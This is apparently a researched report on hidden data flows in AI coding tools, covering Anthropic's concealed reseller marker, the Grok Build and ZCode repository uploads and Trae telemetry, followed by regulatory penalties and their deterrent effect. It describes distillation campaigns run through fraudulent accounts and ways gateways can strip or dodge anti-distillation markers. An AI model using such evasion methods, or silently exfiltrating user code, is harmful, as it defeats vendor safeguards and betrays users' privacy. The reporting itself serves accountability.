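Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, citing national security. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* says that Chinese AI developers get around this by using services that resell access. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

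In June Anthropic told American lawmakers that Alibaba had carried out the largest such campaign so far. That accusation became the background to the marker story, but the marker had already been in use for two months. The February cases are more likely to have prompted the marker.

Belanger cites research from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences that found substantial signs of distillation in most of the Chinese models it examined. One of Alibaba's Qwen models sometimes identified itself as Claude. These results make distillation from Claude plausible, but they do not confirm Anthropic's figures or show who ran the accounts. Alibaba had not commented on the accusation when Belanger wrote. She notes that distillation is legal and that leading American companies do it too. Anthropic objects that these campaigns broke its terms of use.

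The Washington Post found people reselling subscriptions that normally cost $100 a month for as little as $12. Some commenters on Hacker News said, without citing sources, that resellers pay with stolen credit cards and sell records of their customers' sessions to AI developers. If they are right, the marker could have protected some of the people it identified.

### Did it have to be hidden?

Thereallo accepted that Anthropic had a reason to look for resellers and called the marker "not a malicious feature", but objected to its disguise. Anthropic could have put the result in a labelled telemetry field, documented it and mentioned it in the release notes.

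A commenter on Hacker News called this naive, because a dishonest gateway would delete the labelled field or change its value. The source code leaked in March provides some evidence for this. It contained another defence against distillation, which added fake tool definitions to requests, and ModemGuides' *Claude Code Leak* reports that a gateway could defeat it by removing the relevant field. A gateway can't delete the sentence with the date as easily, and its operator first has to know that the punctuation carries a signal.

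Hiding the signal also makes evasion harder over time, because a reseller who removes one hidden marker has to inspect every new version for another. Another commenter compared this to forging banknotes, where copying every security feature every time is harder than copying one. A single employee who installs an update before it has been inspected could expose the operation.

But this marker was weak even while it was secret. Changing the computer's time zone and moving the gateway to a new domain would have defeated it. It could catch careless resellers, and Anthropic may have wanted only a rough count of them. A large AI developer that knew what to look for could easily evade it. The secrecy therefore helped Anthropic less than the argument about banknotes suggests.

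Thereallo goes too far in the other direction by saying that the marker mostly punished normal developers doing unusual but legitimate things. An ordinary company's gateway matched neither list, so its staff sent the same sentence as everybody else unless their computers were set to Chinese time. The marker could have flagged someone who used a listed routing service for an innocent reason, but nobody has shown that Anthropic acted against such a person because of the marker.

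The stronger complaint is that disguising the marker, in Thereallo's words, "makes every other privacy claim harder to believe". Customers rely on Anthropic's documentation being complete, and the company had left this flow of data out and taken trouble to hide it. Some people defended Anthropic by quoting its privacy policy, which says it collects information about the technology on users' devices. That wording may cover a time zone, but it is the kind of disclosure Sears relied on, and nobody could have learned about the marker from it.

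Even without a labelled field, Anthropic could have announced that Claude Code checks custom gateways for signs of resale and marks some requests, while keeping the list and the marking method secret. The drawback is that resellers would have known to look for a marker. But other users, including security teams that have to account for what leaves their networks, would also have known about the checks and the marking. According to Penligent, customers expect an online service to look for fraud on its own servers and keep its methods private, but they don't expect a program with access to their files to hide a message in its own requests.

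Developers were divided. According to Agentpedia, the main Reddit thread got about 1,500 upvotes, but only 73% of votes were favourable, and its most popular comment mocked the fuss. Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude Code within days. In November 2026 Anthropic added a plainly named field for custom addresses, "anthropic.custom_base_url", though the field is in the monitoring data that companies can collect about their own use of the product.

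### The browser files

Anthropic had already faced a complaint about undisclosed software in April 2026. It concerned Claude Desktop, its app for Mac and Windows. Alexander Hanff, a privacy campaigner, found a file from Anthropic in one of the Brave browser's folders. He wrote in *Anthropic silently installed a spyware bridge on my machine*, on his blog That Privacy Guy, that he had not put it there or been told about it.

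The file was a native messaging manifest. Browsers normally keep extensions away from the rest of the computer, but a manifest makes an exception for the extensions it lists, letting them start a particular program and exchange messages with it. This one named a helper program inside the Claude app and was meant for the extension that lets Claude use sites where the user is signed in.

Hanff had not installed the extension, so nothing could start the helper and the file did nothing. Anthropic had prepared the connection in advance, presumably so that the extension would work as soon as somebody added it. But this meant that the Claude app had changed the settings of another company's browser, and arranged a way out of that browser's restrictions, for a person who had not asked for either.

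Hanff called this spyware. Malwarebytes and others rejected the word but not the complaint. A manifest is a short text file that permits a connection. It doesn't collect information about people or send it to someone else, as spyware does. Anthropic also hadn't disguised the file, which was in the standard folder with the description "Claude Browser Extension Native Host". On the scale, the browser file belongs under "not disclosed", a step below the marker.

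Hanff also argued that the files were illegal in the European Union. In a message to Anthropic published on That Privacy Guy, he demanded an update that removed them and cited Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, which requires a company to get informed consent before storing information on someone's device, unless the storage is strictly necessary for a service the person has requested. That exception is difficult to apply to someone who has not installed the extension, since Claude Desktop works without it. Anthropic could have avoided the problem by waiting until a user added the extension, then asking permission to create the file.

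## What did Grok Build, ZCode and other coding tools upload?

Anthropic's hidden marker carried three yes-or-no answers. Less than two weeks after it became public, a researcher showed that another coding agent, Grok Build, was uploading entire repositories. A repository contains a project's files and the record of all earlier versions, which most developers keep with a program called Git. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which is now part of SpaceX and also calls itself SpaceXAI, makes Grok Build. In September 2026, another developer found that ZCode, from the Chinese AI company Zhipu, did much the same.

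The earlier versions can be more sensitive than the current files. If a developer saves a password in a project by mistake and later deletes it, the password stays in the history. The history also keeps abandoned work and notes that nobody expected an outsider to read.

### The file Grok had no reason to open

In *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (2026), a researcher who publishes as cereblab describes a traffic analysis of Grok Build 0.2.93. The main test went as follows:

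1. cereblab routed Grok's traffic through an intercepting proxy, a program that sits between the client and the internet and records what passes. The traffic was encrypted, so cereblab first added the proxy's root certificate to the computer, which let the proxy read it much as Superfish had on Lenovo's laptops.
2. cereblab planted a marker, a unique string of characters, in one file of a real project. If the string turned up in the recorded traffic, it must have come from that file.
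3. cereblab gave Grok the prompt "Reply with exactly: OK. Do not read or open any files."
4. cereblab searched the recorded requests for the marker.

Grok uploaded 152 kilobytes to a storage address anyway, and xAI's server accepted the upload. It was a Git bundle, a single file from which Git can rebuild a repository. cereblab rebuilt the repository and got 47 files and the project's full history. The files included the one that Grok had no reason to open, with its marker intact. A second, unrelated project gave the same result.

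Planted markers help show what is in an upload, whereas ordinary traffic analysis shows only its size and destination. They also rule out the innocent explanation that the file was uploaded because the model read it, since Grok sent its conversation with the model to a different address.

To see how large the uploads could get, cereblab ran Grok on a 12 GB repository of random data, which compression can't shrink. When cereblab stopped recording, Grok had sent 192 KB to the model and 5.10 GiB to storage, about 27,800 times as much. 192 KB is far too small to hold the files, so the model could not have read them.

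The ratio depends mainly on the size of the repository, and a smaller repository would have produced a much smaller ratio. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* reads too much into it by presenting it as the amount of data sent compared with the amount the task needed. Better evidence that the task did not need the upload is that xAI's storage accepted another 76 uploads after cereblab's free allowance ran out during the test and the model stopped answering.

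A separate test used a file containing a fake password and access key. When Grok read the file, it sent the contents unaltered to the model, which is normal for a coding agent. It also packed them into an archive for storage, so xAI kept a copy of the credentials as well as processing them.

Other people found signs of the same behaviour. A commenter on cereblab's page checked an identical copy of the program, and its log listed 339 queued uploads from four repositories. In one session, the program treated the user's entire home folder as the repository. *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (Willison, 2026) quotes someone who ran Grok in a home folder and saw it upload "my SSH keys, my password manager database, my documents, photos, videos, everything".

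According to The Hacker News, a security news site, cereblab also tested competing coding agents and found that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex sent no repository bundle. Google's Gemini sent none while idle, but it reached a usage limit before finishing a realistic task.

### A setting for something else

cereblab turned off Grok's "Improve the model" setting and repeated the test, but Grok still uploaded the whole repository. The server's reply to the client still listed uploads as enabled. The setting controlled whether xAI could train models on the data, not whether the data left the computer.

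Someone who turned it off could easily have thought they had done both. The commenter with the 339 queued uploads found that a line in a configuration file did block the repository upload, but a user would have had to know about the upload to look for it.

cereblab found no mention of the upload in the installer or the quick-start guide, though this was not a search of everything xAI had published. That puts it at "not disclosed" on the scale of concealment. xAI hadn't disguised it. The name of the storage area, "grok-code-session-traces", was in the program in plain text, and the client kept a readable log of its uploads.

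The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud* makes the more serious accusation that xAI had marketed the tool with the claim that "nothing from your codebase transmitted to xAI servers during a session". If xAI said this about the ordinary product, it contradicted its own promise, which puts the case at the far end of the scale. But the article doesn't say where the claim appeared, and the claim could never have been true of an agent whose model runs in xAI's data centres.

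### What cereblab did not prove

cereblab did not show that xAI trained models on anybody's code, or that any employee looked at it. The tests covered what Grok sent and what xAI's servers accepted.

They also did not show a complete upload of the 12 GB repository, because cereblab stopped the recording while Grok was still sending. For three smaller repositories, the only evidence is cereblab's own account, as the logs were not kept. The fake credentials did not look like real access keys, so the tests could not rule out that Grok had a filter that recognised real ones. Cereblab did not test whether Grok uploaded files that a developer had told Git to ignore.

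cereblab retracted one conclusion altogether. At first the large uploads seemed to fail, after which Grok deleted them from the disk. cereblab had inferred this from a tool that measured the traffic of a single process and showed less than a megabyte leaving. The tool missed a second process that handled uploads, and it missed data going straight to Google's servers. An earlier draft had made a mistake in the other direction, taking an emptying upload queue as proof of success when the queue also empties if Grok gives up. Both mistakes came from indirect evidence, and the recorded requests settled the matter.

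### What xAI said and what it changed

cereblab published on 12 July. The next day, the same copy of Grok Build stopped uploading repositories. cereblab ran it six more times and recorded no uploads to storage, and another developer, Peter Dedene, found the same new setting on his account. Neither had installed an update, so xAI had used a server-side switch. A later analysis of version 0.2.99 found the upload code still in the program, according to The Hacker News, so at that point xAI could have turned it back on without telling anyone.

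In its first public reply, xAI said it stored no code from businesses with a "zero data retention" agreement. Everyone else could type /privacy to stop retention and delete what xAI already had. cereblab tested the command and found that it changed what xAI said it would keep, but not what the client sent. Deletion may also have been slow. Noqta reports that one user opted out with the command, queried xAI's storage a day later, and found all 143 of their archives still there. This is a single user's account, and a company may need more than a day to delete data, but xAI gave no timetable.

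Musk wrote that keeping some data helped with debugging and that "your privacy settings are always respected" (quoted by Gergely in *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*). The claim about privacy settings may be literally true, because Grok had a setting about training and nobody has shown that xAI trained on the code of people who turned it off. On 15 July, xAI similarly claimed that when users had disabled data upload, "this choice was respected". That might be true for anyone who had found the line in the configuration file that disabled uploads. But both statements were misleading to users who had relied on the setting in the menu.

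Musk also promised on 13 July that all uploaded user data would be "completely and utterly deleted". Two days later, after Sam Altman of OpenAI needled him about the uploads, xAI published Grok Build's source code. Willison found that a function for uploading session data now always returned the same error message. xAI published the code without its revision history, so it does not show when the uploads began or how they changed.

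Outsiders have confirmed that the uploads stopped, but nobody independent has confirmed the deletion. xAI has not explained why it wanted entire repositories. Axios lists other details the company has not disclosed, including how many people were affected, whether anyone opened the data and which versions uploaded repositories. Without knowing the versions, we can't tell how long the uploads went undetected.

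Gergely guesses that a few engineers wanted to make debugging easier. That would explain why xAI kept a record of what the agent did, but it doesn't explain well why xAI uploaded years of project history. Somebody had to build the packing, the queue and the storage, so the upload can't have been an accident.

### ZCode and the archive that nobody could open

Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, launched ZCode around mid-July 2026. ZCode had roughly two million users by mid-September, according to a broker's figures in 古月 (2026), *智谱ZCode“偷传代码”风波*, a report on the Chinese business site Caijing.

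One of them, a developer who writes as ferstar, was clearing space on a small MacBook and noticed that ZCode's folder took up more than 700 MB. It contained a 313 MB encrypted file and a record of 564 failed attempts to upload it. In *Inside ZCode* (ferstar, 2026), published on 18 September, ferstar reconstructs how the file got there:

1. The client asked Zhipu's server for permission to upload. The server sent back that permission and a public key, which can lock data but not unlock it.
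2. The client packed the project into a single archive and encrypted it with a new, random key. It then locked that key with Zhipu's public key.
3. It sent the archive directly to storage that Zhipu rented from Alibaba Cloud, which notified Zhipu when an archive arrived.

Only Zhipu had the private key that could reverse the second step, so neither ferstar nor ZCode could open the archive on ferstar's disk. But the client had left an unencrypted list of the contents beside it, with 42,411 files from a commercial project. By size, 86.6% came from Git's own folder. Most of that was cached copies of large files, and about 30% of the total was the project's earlier versions. The remaining 13.4% was current source code.

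ZCode had rules for leaving out key files and anything over one megabyte. According to Huxiu's *智谱ZCode传包风波，那些没回答的事* (2026), the client applied them only after including everything in Git's folder, so the rules did not protect a password that had once been part of the project.

The 313 MB archive never left ferstar's machine, although some coverage said it had. Stan (2026), in *Z.ai ZCode is open source now, minus its commit history*, reports that a smaller archive, containing a public repository of 538 files, did leave the machine. The developer Feng Ruohang repeated the investigation on his own Mac and found at least one archive that the server had marked as received. Cornelißen (2026), in *ZCode lädt Git-Historie heimlich hoch*, describes a third investigation that confirmed the mechanism on two test machines.

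As with Grok, turning off the relevant settings did not stop ZCode's client from packing and uploading data. One setting, called "optimise experience", controlled training, and another controlled whether the server indexed the archive after receiving it. When ferstar deleted the waiting archive, ZCode made a new one within half an hour.

ferstar argues that a key only the server can use has one purpose, to let the server read the code. The encryption alone doesn't prove bad intent, since locking data so that only its recipient can open it is also how a careful company would protect customers' code on rented storage. But it does undermine one of Zhipu's explanations, that the function helped users return to earlier versions of their work. An archive that the client can't open is no use for that unless the server sends it back.

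### Zhipu's apology and the release notes

Zhipu apologised within hours. iFeng's *智谱ZCode就代码库数据上传致歉* (2026) summarises the statement, in which Zhipu blamed a function called "code repository indexing". The function was on by default after launch and supported Repo Wiki, a feature that wrote documentation for a project. Zhipu said that generating a wiki page could trigger an upload, but that the company destroyed the data immediately afterwards and had already fixed the problem. It promised to publish ZCode's source code and invite outside reviewers, and it gave every user an extra reset of their weekly usage allowance.

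Zhipu apologized promptly, but its explanation did not fit the evidence well. ferstar had found that ZCode made an archive before each prompt, whether or not the user wanted a wiki page. Huxiu points out that Zhipu described the indexing as local, so there was no reason to upload the project. It also notes that ZCode's documentation said the wiki feature didn't read the project's history.

Huxiu also reports that the release notes for ZCode version 3.12.2, dated 16 September, two days before the exposure, listed a reduction in the memory used by "repository snapshot upload". This is good evidence that Zhipu was maintaining the upload on purpose, since its engineers must have known about the feature to reduce its memory use. The line had disappeared from the notes by the time Huxiu wrote. Such a short phrase hardly counts as disclosure, but deleting it made Zhipu look worse.

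The problem may not have been fixed when Zhipu said it was. Some users reported seeing uploads after the apology, according to 古月. The next day, the company released version 3.14.0 with a note about fixing abnormal uploads.

On 21 September Zhipu published ZCode's source code and apologised again. In its statement, which 杨 reprints in *智谱 ZCode 官宣开源* (2026), Zhipu promised that it had kept none of the uploaded code and had never trained on it. It also reported two outside checks. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, found no data in the storage area. The security company NSFOCUS found that Zhipu had deleted the storage area and everything in it. Both said that version 3.14.0 no longer had the functions that created and uploaded archives.

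Zhipu did more than xAI to support its promise of deletion. ferstar, who had no reason to favour Zhipu, also confirmed that the upload code was gone. But an empty storage area can't show whether somebody copied or decrypted an archive before the data was removed. TechNode's *Zhipu says ZCode removed repository-upload paths after data controversy* (2026) notes that Zhipu had not published the full audit reports or said anything about past access. As with Grok Build, the published code didn't include its real history, only two entries.

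Zhipu also announced an option to stop its model platform from storing what customers send. TechNode's *Zhipu open-sources ZCode after data dispute and plans no-retention controls for MaaS* (2026) reports that customers have to apply for it and that it doesn't cover uploaded files or batch requests. Some companies had sent Zhipu letters demanding that it take responsibility for the uploads. Zhipu said their accusations were false, according to Caixin's *智谱被指未经用户允许上传数据 随后致歉并开源ZCode* (2026).

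### Did they want the code for training?

Huxiu gives the best argument that the uploads would have been valuable. Public code is plentiful, so another few million private files would add little to a model's training. Records of how and why real projects changed are much scarcer. ZCode captured the project before each prompt and let users undo the agent's changes, so in principle Zhipu could see the request, the starting code, the result and whether the user accepted it. AI developers pay people a lot to produce such examples. Grok Build made a similar record by bundling the code before and after each turn of the conversation.

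But Huxiu points out that the archives were a clumsy way to collect such examples. A company that wanted them would save the prompts and edits, and would not pay to store hundreds of megabytes of cached files. Huxiu thinks the more likely explanation is aggressive product decisions and lazy engineering, and that engineers reused a general packing routine that took in everything. This fits the evidence about ZCode somewhat better, but both explanations could be true, because a company can collect too much out of laziness and find a use for it later. No one outside the companies has shown that either one trained on the uploads.

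In both cases the upload was covert, because the company deliberately built it and didn't tell users about it. The motive still matters to users because it affects what the company might do with the next batch of data.

### Trae and the rest of the program

In an earlier case, a coding tool kept making network calls after a user turned off its telemetry. The tool was Trae, a code editor from TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, that adds AI features to the open-source parts of Microsoft's Visual Studio Code. In July 2025, a developer known as segmentationf4u1t turned off Trae's telemetry and recorded its traffic. The editor still made about 500 network calls in seven minutes and transferred around 26 MB, according to TechRadar's *ByteDance AI tool Trae caught collecting user data*.

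The developer's own summary, *Performance and telemetry analysis of Trae IDE, ByteDance's VSCode fork*, lists the data Trae sent with the setting off, including hardware details, permanent identifiers for the user and the machine, the types of file that were open, and time spent in the editor. Trae sent batches of data more often after the developer opted out. The developer calls the switch "purely cosmetic". The listed items describe the user and the computer, not the code, so this was a much smaller collection than Grok's or ZCode's.

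The same developer had complained that Trae used too much memory. ByteDance addressed that first by releasing version 2.0.2, which used less than half as much, but Neowin's *ByteDance's VS Code fork Trae is a resource hog* says the editor stayed connected to ByteDance's servers even with telemetry off.

ByteDance responded to the telemetry complaint on 30 July by changing the text beside the switch. Windows Central's *ByteDance clarifies concerns over Trae, its fork of Microsoft’s Visual Studio Code* quotes the new text, which says that the switch covers only data collected through the Visual Studio Code framework and that telemetry from "other Trae tools" would continue. ByteDance may have inherited the switch with Microsoft's code and carelessly failed to connect it to the telemetry it added itself. After 30 July, though, it was choosing to leave users without a switch for the remaining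 telemetry. The new label was more honest than the old one, but Windows Central still had to ask what the other tools were.

One accusation against ByteDance was wrong. The developer had said that Trae's Discord server silenced people for discussing tracking, but an automatic filter had reacted to the word "tokens", apparently to keep out talk of cryptocurrency. The developer later corrected the report.

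## What did regulators and courts do, and did it deter anyone?

Sony BMG, Sears, Lenovo, Vizio and Avast all settled with the FTC under the same clause of American law, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A company deceives customers if its statements or omissions are likely to mislead a reasonable person about something that would affect their choices. It treats them unfairly if it causes substantial harm that they could not reasonably have avoided and that no benefit outweighs. The FTC does not have to prove that anyone meant to mislead or harm customers, so it could act against Sony BMG without deciding whether the company had made a mistake or taken a calculated risk.

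### Deception and unfairness, case by case

In its January 2007 settlement with Sony BMG, the FTC alleged both deception and unfairness. It said that selling the CDs without adequately disclosing that they installed software, limited copying and monitored people's listening was deceptive. It said that installing software without consent was unfair when the software exposed computers to attack. It also treated hiding the software and providing no uninstaller as unfair in themselves, which implies that keeping owners from finding and removing a program harms them even if the program does nothing else.

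Sony BMG had to get consent before installing copy protection, provide an uninstaller, and pay up to $150 to customers who had damaged their computers trying to remove the software. Mulligan and Perzanowski point out that its licence had tried to cap its liability at $5. Sony BMG also had to stop using the listening data it had already gathered. The company maintained that it had not collected personal data without consent, and an auditor it hired supported that position, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Sony BMG Settles Suit over CD Rootkit Software*. That position is consistent with the requirement to stop using the data only if an IP address and an album code don't count as personal data.

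The Sears case was about whether a company can be liable for deception when its licence is accurate. Alan Raul, a lawyer who commented on the proposed order, objected that it cast doubt on agreements people accept by clicking a button, which courts routinely enforce. The FTC (2009) replied that such an agreement can be a valid contract, but that the company could still be liable if disclosure in the licence alone didn't correct a misleading impression created elsewhere. It said it would judge each case by what information mattered to customers and by the overall impression they got.

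The FTC's order required Sears to destroy the data it had collected. If Sears offered tracking software again, it had to explain, before installation and separately from the licence, what the software would collect. In 2018, at Sears's request, the agency narrowed the order to exempt software that tracks only its own use. The exemption covers ordinary telemetry of the kind Zed collects.

In the Vizio case, the FTC treated the tracking itself as unfair, separately from the misleading menu. Maureen Ohlhausen, then the agency's acting head, supported the settlement but questioned whether collecting viewing data without permission caused "substantial" harm. In the Lenovo case, the agency treated a failure to check a supplier's work as unfair, alleging that Lenovo missed the security holes in VisualDiscovery because it had not assessed the risks of software it preloaded (FTC, 2017). A company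 that says, as Sony BMG did, that it did not know what its supplier had built may now be admitting to a violation.

The Avast case was mostly about broken promises. According to the FTC, Avast's subsidiary Jumpshot contracted to give the advertising group Omnicom an "All Clicks Feed" for half of its customers in six countries, and the contract let Omnicom combine the feed with data brokers' records on individual users. In its final order, the FTC required Avast to delete the browsing histories and any products or algorithms derived from them.

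These five cases carry less legal weight than they may seem to. A settlement binds only the company that signs it, companies that settle with the FTC normally admit nothing, and no judge ruled on the agency's legal theories.

### Consent under European law

European law puts more weight on who controls the device. Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, which Hanff cited against Claude Desktop, requires consent to store or read information on a device unless doing so is strictly necessary. The rule applies even if no one shows that a user was misled or harmed.

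In the 2019 Planet49 case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent. It also ruled that Article 5(3) applies whether or not the information is personal. National authorities have mostly enforced the rule against websites. In 2020, for example, France's data-protection authority fined Google €100 million over advertising cookies.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers only personal data. It requires companies to have a legal basis for using that data and to tell people clearly how they use it. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In 2024 the Czech data protection authority fined Avast 351 million crowns, about $15 million, for passing the data of some 100 million users to Jumpshot. Avast had claimed the data was anonymous, but the authority found that at least some users could still be identified.

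Regulators sometimes get results without a fine. In July 2016, France's data protection authority gave Microsoft three months to stop collecting excessive data through Windows 10. It closed the case a year later, after Microsoft cut back its telemetry.

### What the settlements cost

The table below covers settlements with American authorities. The delay runs from public exposure to the announcement of the federal settlement, except for Cummins, an engine maker whose software the EPA itself discovered.

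| Case | Delay | Paid to authorities | Main conduct terms | Individuals punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony BMG | 15 months | $1.5 million to California and Texas, $4.25 million to other states | Consent, an uninstaller, CD exchanges | None |
| Sears | 17 months | Nothing | Disclosure outside the licence, destruction of data | None |
| Vizio | 15 months | $2.2 million | Consent, deletion of older data, privacy programme | None |
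| Lenovo | 30 months | $3.5 million | Consent, 20-year security programme with outside audits | None |
| Avast | 49 months | $16.5 million, intended for customers | Limits on selling browsing data, deletion, privacy programme | None |
| Volkswagen | 16 months | $4.3 billion | Buybacks and repairs, outside monitor for three years | Yes, in the US and Germany |
| Cummins | More than five years after the EPA's discovery | $1.675 billion | Recall, extended warranty, internal reforms | None |

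Companies sometimes paid more to settle customers' lawsuits than they paid regulators. Vizio settled one for $17 million, nearly eight times what it paid the authorities. Lenovo and Superfish together paid $8.3 million to settle another. Sony BMG also compensated buyers of both kinds of disc, according to the EFF's *FAQ on the Sony BMG settlement*.

### Five dollars a laptop

Lenovo's $3.5 million went to 32 states, as SecurityWeek's *Lenovo Settles FTC Charges Over Superfish Adware* reports, and the FTC got nothing. Americans had bought about 750,000 laptops with VisualDiscovery:

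$3.5 million ÷ 750,000 = $4.67 per laptop

Volkswagen's American penalties consisted of a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, on about 585,000 cars:

$4.3 billion ÷ 585,000 = about $7,350 per car

That is nearly 1,600 times as much. Both figures leave out compensation to buyers and the cost of repairs. Vizio's penalty was smaller still, at $2.2 million for the 11 million televisions the FTC (2017) counted, or 20 cents each.

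Much of the gap comes from the laws involved. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act. It must first obtain an order, and the company faces a penalty only if it breaches that order. At the time of the Lenovo case, the penalty was up to $40,654 per violation. The Clean Air Act allowed fines of up to $37,500 for each illegal car without a prior order, so Volkswagen could in theory have been fined up to about $22 billion.

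Volkswagen had also covered up its cheating and pleaded guilty to crimes. Cummins, by comparison, paid a civil penalty under the same law and faced no criminal charge. Its penalty was about $2,660 per truck with a defeat device, which is still 570 times Lenovo's figure. Volkswagen's figure is less than three times Cummins's. The difference between privacy law and emissions law therefore seems to matter far more than whether a case is civil or criminal.

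There were other reasons for the gap. The cars polluted air that everyone breathes, and regulators could measure how much, whereas nobody showed that a criminal had used the security holes in Lenovo's laptops. Cars also cost much more than laptops, and a penalty of $7,350 each would have been more than the price of any laptop Lenovo sold with VisualDiscovery.

A small penalty can still exceed the profit. Lenovo earned no more than $250,000 from the Superfish deal, according to press reports in 2015, and the states alone collected at least 14 times that. A company that had compared these amounts in advance would have turned the deal down, but probably no one at Lenovo did, since the company approved the software without looking at it closely.

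### Did the diesel fines deter anyone?

Emissions law is the best test of deterrence because regulators have punished similar cheating several times over decades. In October 1998, seven makers of heavy diesel engines, including Cummins, settled charges that their engines polluted more on the road than in certification tests. The Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998) describes the $83.4 million civil penalty as the largest in environmental enforcement history.

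On highways, the engines' control software switched to a mode that saved fuel but produced more nitrogen oxides, according to DieselNet, which reports on engine emissions. The settlement covered up to 1.3 million trucks, so the penalty was about $64 per truck. The makers also agreed to other spending, much of it on developing cleaner engines, which brought the total to more than $1 billion, or about $770 per truck. Transport Topics' *'EPA Betrayed Us'* reports that the makers denied cheating and argued that the EPA had known what they were doing.

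In the usual economic model of deterrence, cheating is profitable when the gain is larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. With a penalty of $64 a truck, a maker that gained $65 a truck by cheating would come out ahead even if it was certain to get caught.

Volkswagen's managers approved their defeat device eight years after that settlement. There is some evidence that small fines had influenced the company. In 2016, when shareholders accused it of hiding the problem from them, Volkswagen said it had expected a manageable penalty, citing a 2014 settlement in which Hyundai and Kia paid $100 million over 1.1 million cars, or about $91 per car. This explanation was convenient for Volkswagen, which had to justify not warning investors sooner. But its employees had estimated the possible fines in 2014 and kept the secret for more than a year afterwards.

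Cummins is harder to explain because it had already signed the 1998 settlement. The EPA's *Cummins Engine Company Diesel Engine Clean Air Act Settlement* also lists a later agreement over alleged breaches of that settlement. Yet according to the EPA's *2024 Cummins Inc. Vehicle Emission Control Violations Settlement*, the company equipped 630,000 Ram pickup trucks from model years 2013 to 2019 with defeat devices. These trucks and about 330,000 newer ones also had control functions that Cummins had not disclosed.

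The Volkswagen scandal does not seem to have deterred Cummins either. In September 2015 the EPA warned manufacturers that it would start testing cars in unusual ways to find defeat devices. Volkswagen's penalties followed in January 2017. Cummins's engines still had defeat devices in the 2019 model year. The EPA found the devices in 2018, and the Department of Justice said when it published the settlement that the agency had used the special testing it announced in 2015.

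Cummins admitted no wrongdoing and said it had seen no evidence of bad faith. If its engineers thought the software was legal, a larger fine would not have stopped them, because they would not have expected to pay it. If they knew it was illegal, removing it after 2015 would have meant explaining why the trucks already on the road had it, and a company in that position can easily decide to keep using the software and hope nobody finds it.

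The fines may still have deterred some companies, since one that considered a defeat device in 2016 and decided against it would leave no public record. But neither a modest penalty on Cummins itself nor an enormous one on Volkswagen was enough to make Cummins stop. It was caught by new tests that it could not predict, and the EPA found no defeat devices in the trucks from the model years after 2019.

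### Did the privacy orders deter anyone?

The Sony BMG case led the company to stop putting copy protection on CDs it sold in the United States. But the recall and the bad publicity came more than a year before the FTC's order, so the order probably contributed little to that decision. Lenovo and Vizio began covertly collecting data in 2014, seven years after the order.

Meta is a stronger test of deterrence because it had already been penalized once. In 2012 Facebook accepted an FTC order over broken privacy promises. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order, the largest privacy penalty in American history, and accepted a stricter one with outside assessments. Meta was under the stricter order in September 2024, when it began using phones' local ports to link people's browsing to their accounts. Neither the penalty nor the compulsory privacy reviews prevented this, whether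 or not it violated the order.

The Vizio case doesn't seem to have deterred other television makers much. In December 2025 Texas sued Samsung, Sony, LG, Hisense and TCL, alleging that their sets recorded what people watched without proper consent. Some of the companies do ask for permission during setup, as Vizio had to do after 2017. But Vizio's penalty of 20 cents per television gave the industry little reason to give up a profitable business in viewing data.

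### When is a design a defeat device?

Penalties deter better when companies know what the law forbids, and courts still disagree about defeat devices. On 10 July 2026 the English High Court ruled on test cases against Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Renault, Nissan, and the Stellantis brands Peugeot and Citroën. Around 1.6 million people have brought claims over diesel emissions. The trial examined 20 sample vehicles. Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) reports that the ruling will also apply to about 800,000 similar claims against other carmakers.

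Both sides agreed that the cars did not have to meet the emissions limits outside the official test. The claimants therefore relied mainly on the ban on defeat devices to challenge pollution on the road, and the case depended on what the ban covers. According to the summary of the High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a defeat device must sense one or more features of the test and must operate with the purpose of making the emissions controls work better when it senses them. The claimants could not win just by showing that the controls worked less well on the road.

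That definition is narrower than the one the EU's Court of Justice uses, and the judge, Sara Cockerill, declined to follow several of that court's post-Brexit rulings. Under the narrower definition, she rejected most of the allegations, including all the main ones against Ford, Renault and Nissan. She added that under a broader definition she would have found defeat devices in cars from every lead manufacturer, although most of the individual allegations would still have failed.

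She did find against Peugeot-Citroën over a fuel-injection strategy in some older cars, and against Mercedes over a coolant-temperature setting that Mercedes had removed in a December 2015 update. Leigh Day (2026), a law firm for the claimants, says both detected the emissions test the way Volkswagen's did. It concedes that the judge was not persuaded that the Mercedes device had changed emissions in the car examined.

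The judge ruled against the carmakers on another point that could matter later, finding that owners can sue directly for a breach of the emissions rules. Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026) calls this "a significant consolation" for the claimants, who would otherwise have had to rely on grounds such as breach of contract. Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026) announces that the claimants' lawyers plan to ask the Court of Appeal for permission to appeal. Mercedes and Stellantis were also considering appeals. The court scheduled a further trial for October 2026 to decide what any breaches were worth.

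### Eleven years of Volkswagen trials

Volkswagen is the only company in the table whose staff have gone to prison. American courts acted quickly, and in 2017 they sentenced James Liang, an engineer, to 40 months and Oliver Schmidt, a manager who had dealt with the regulators, to seven years.

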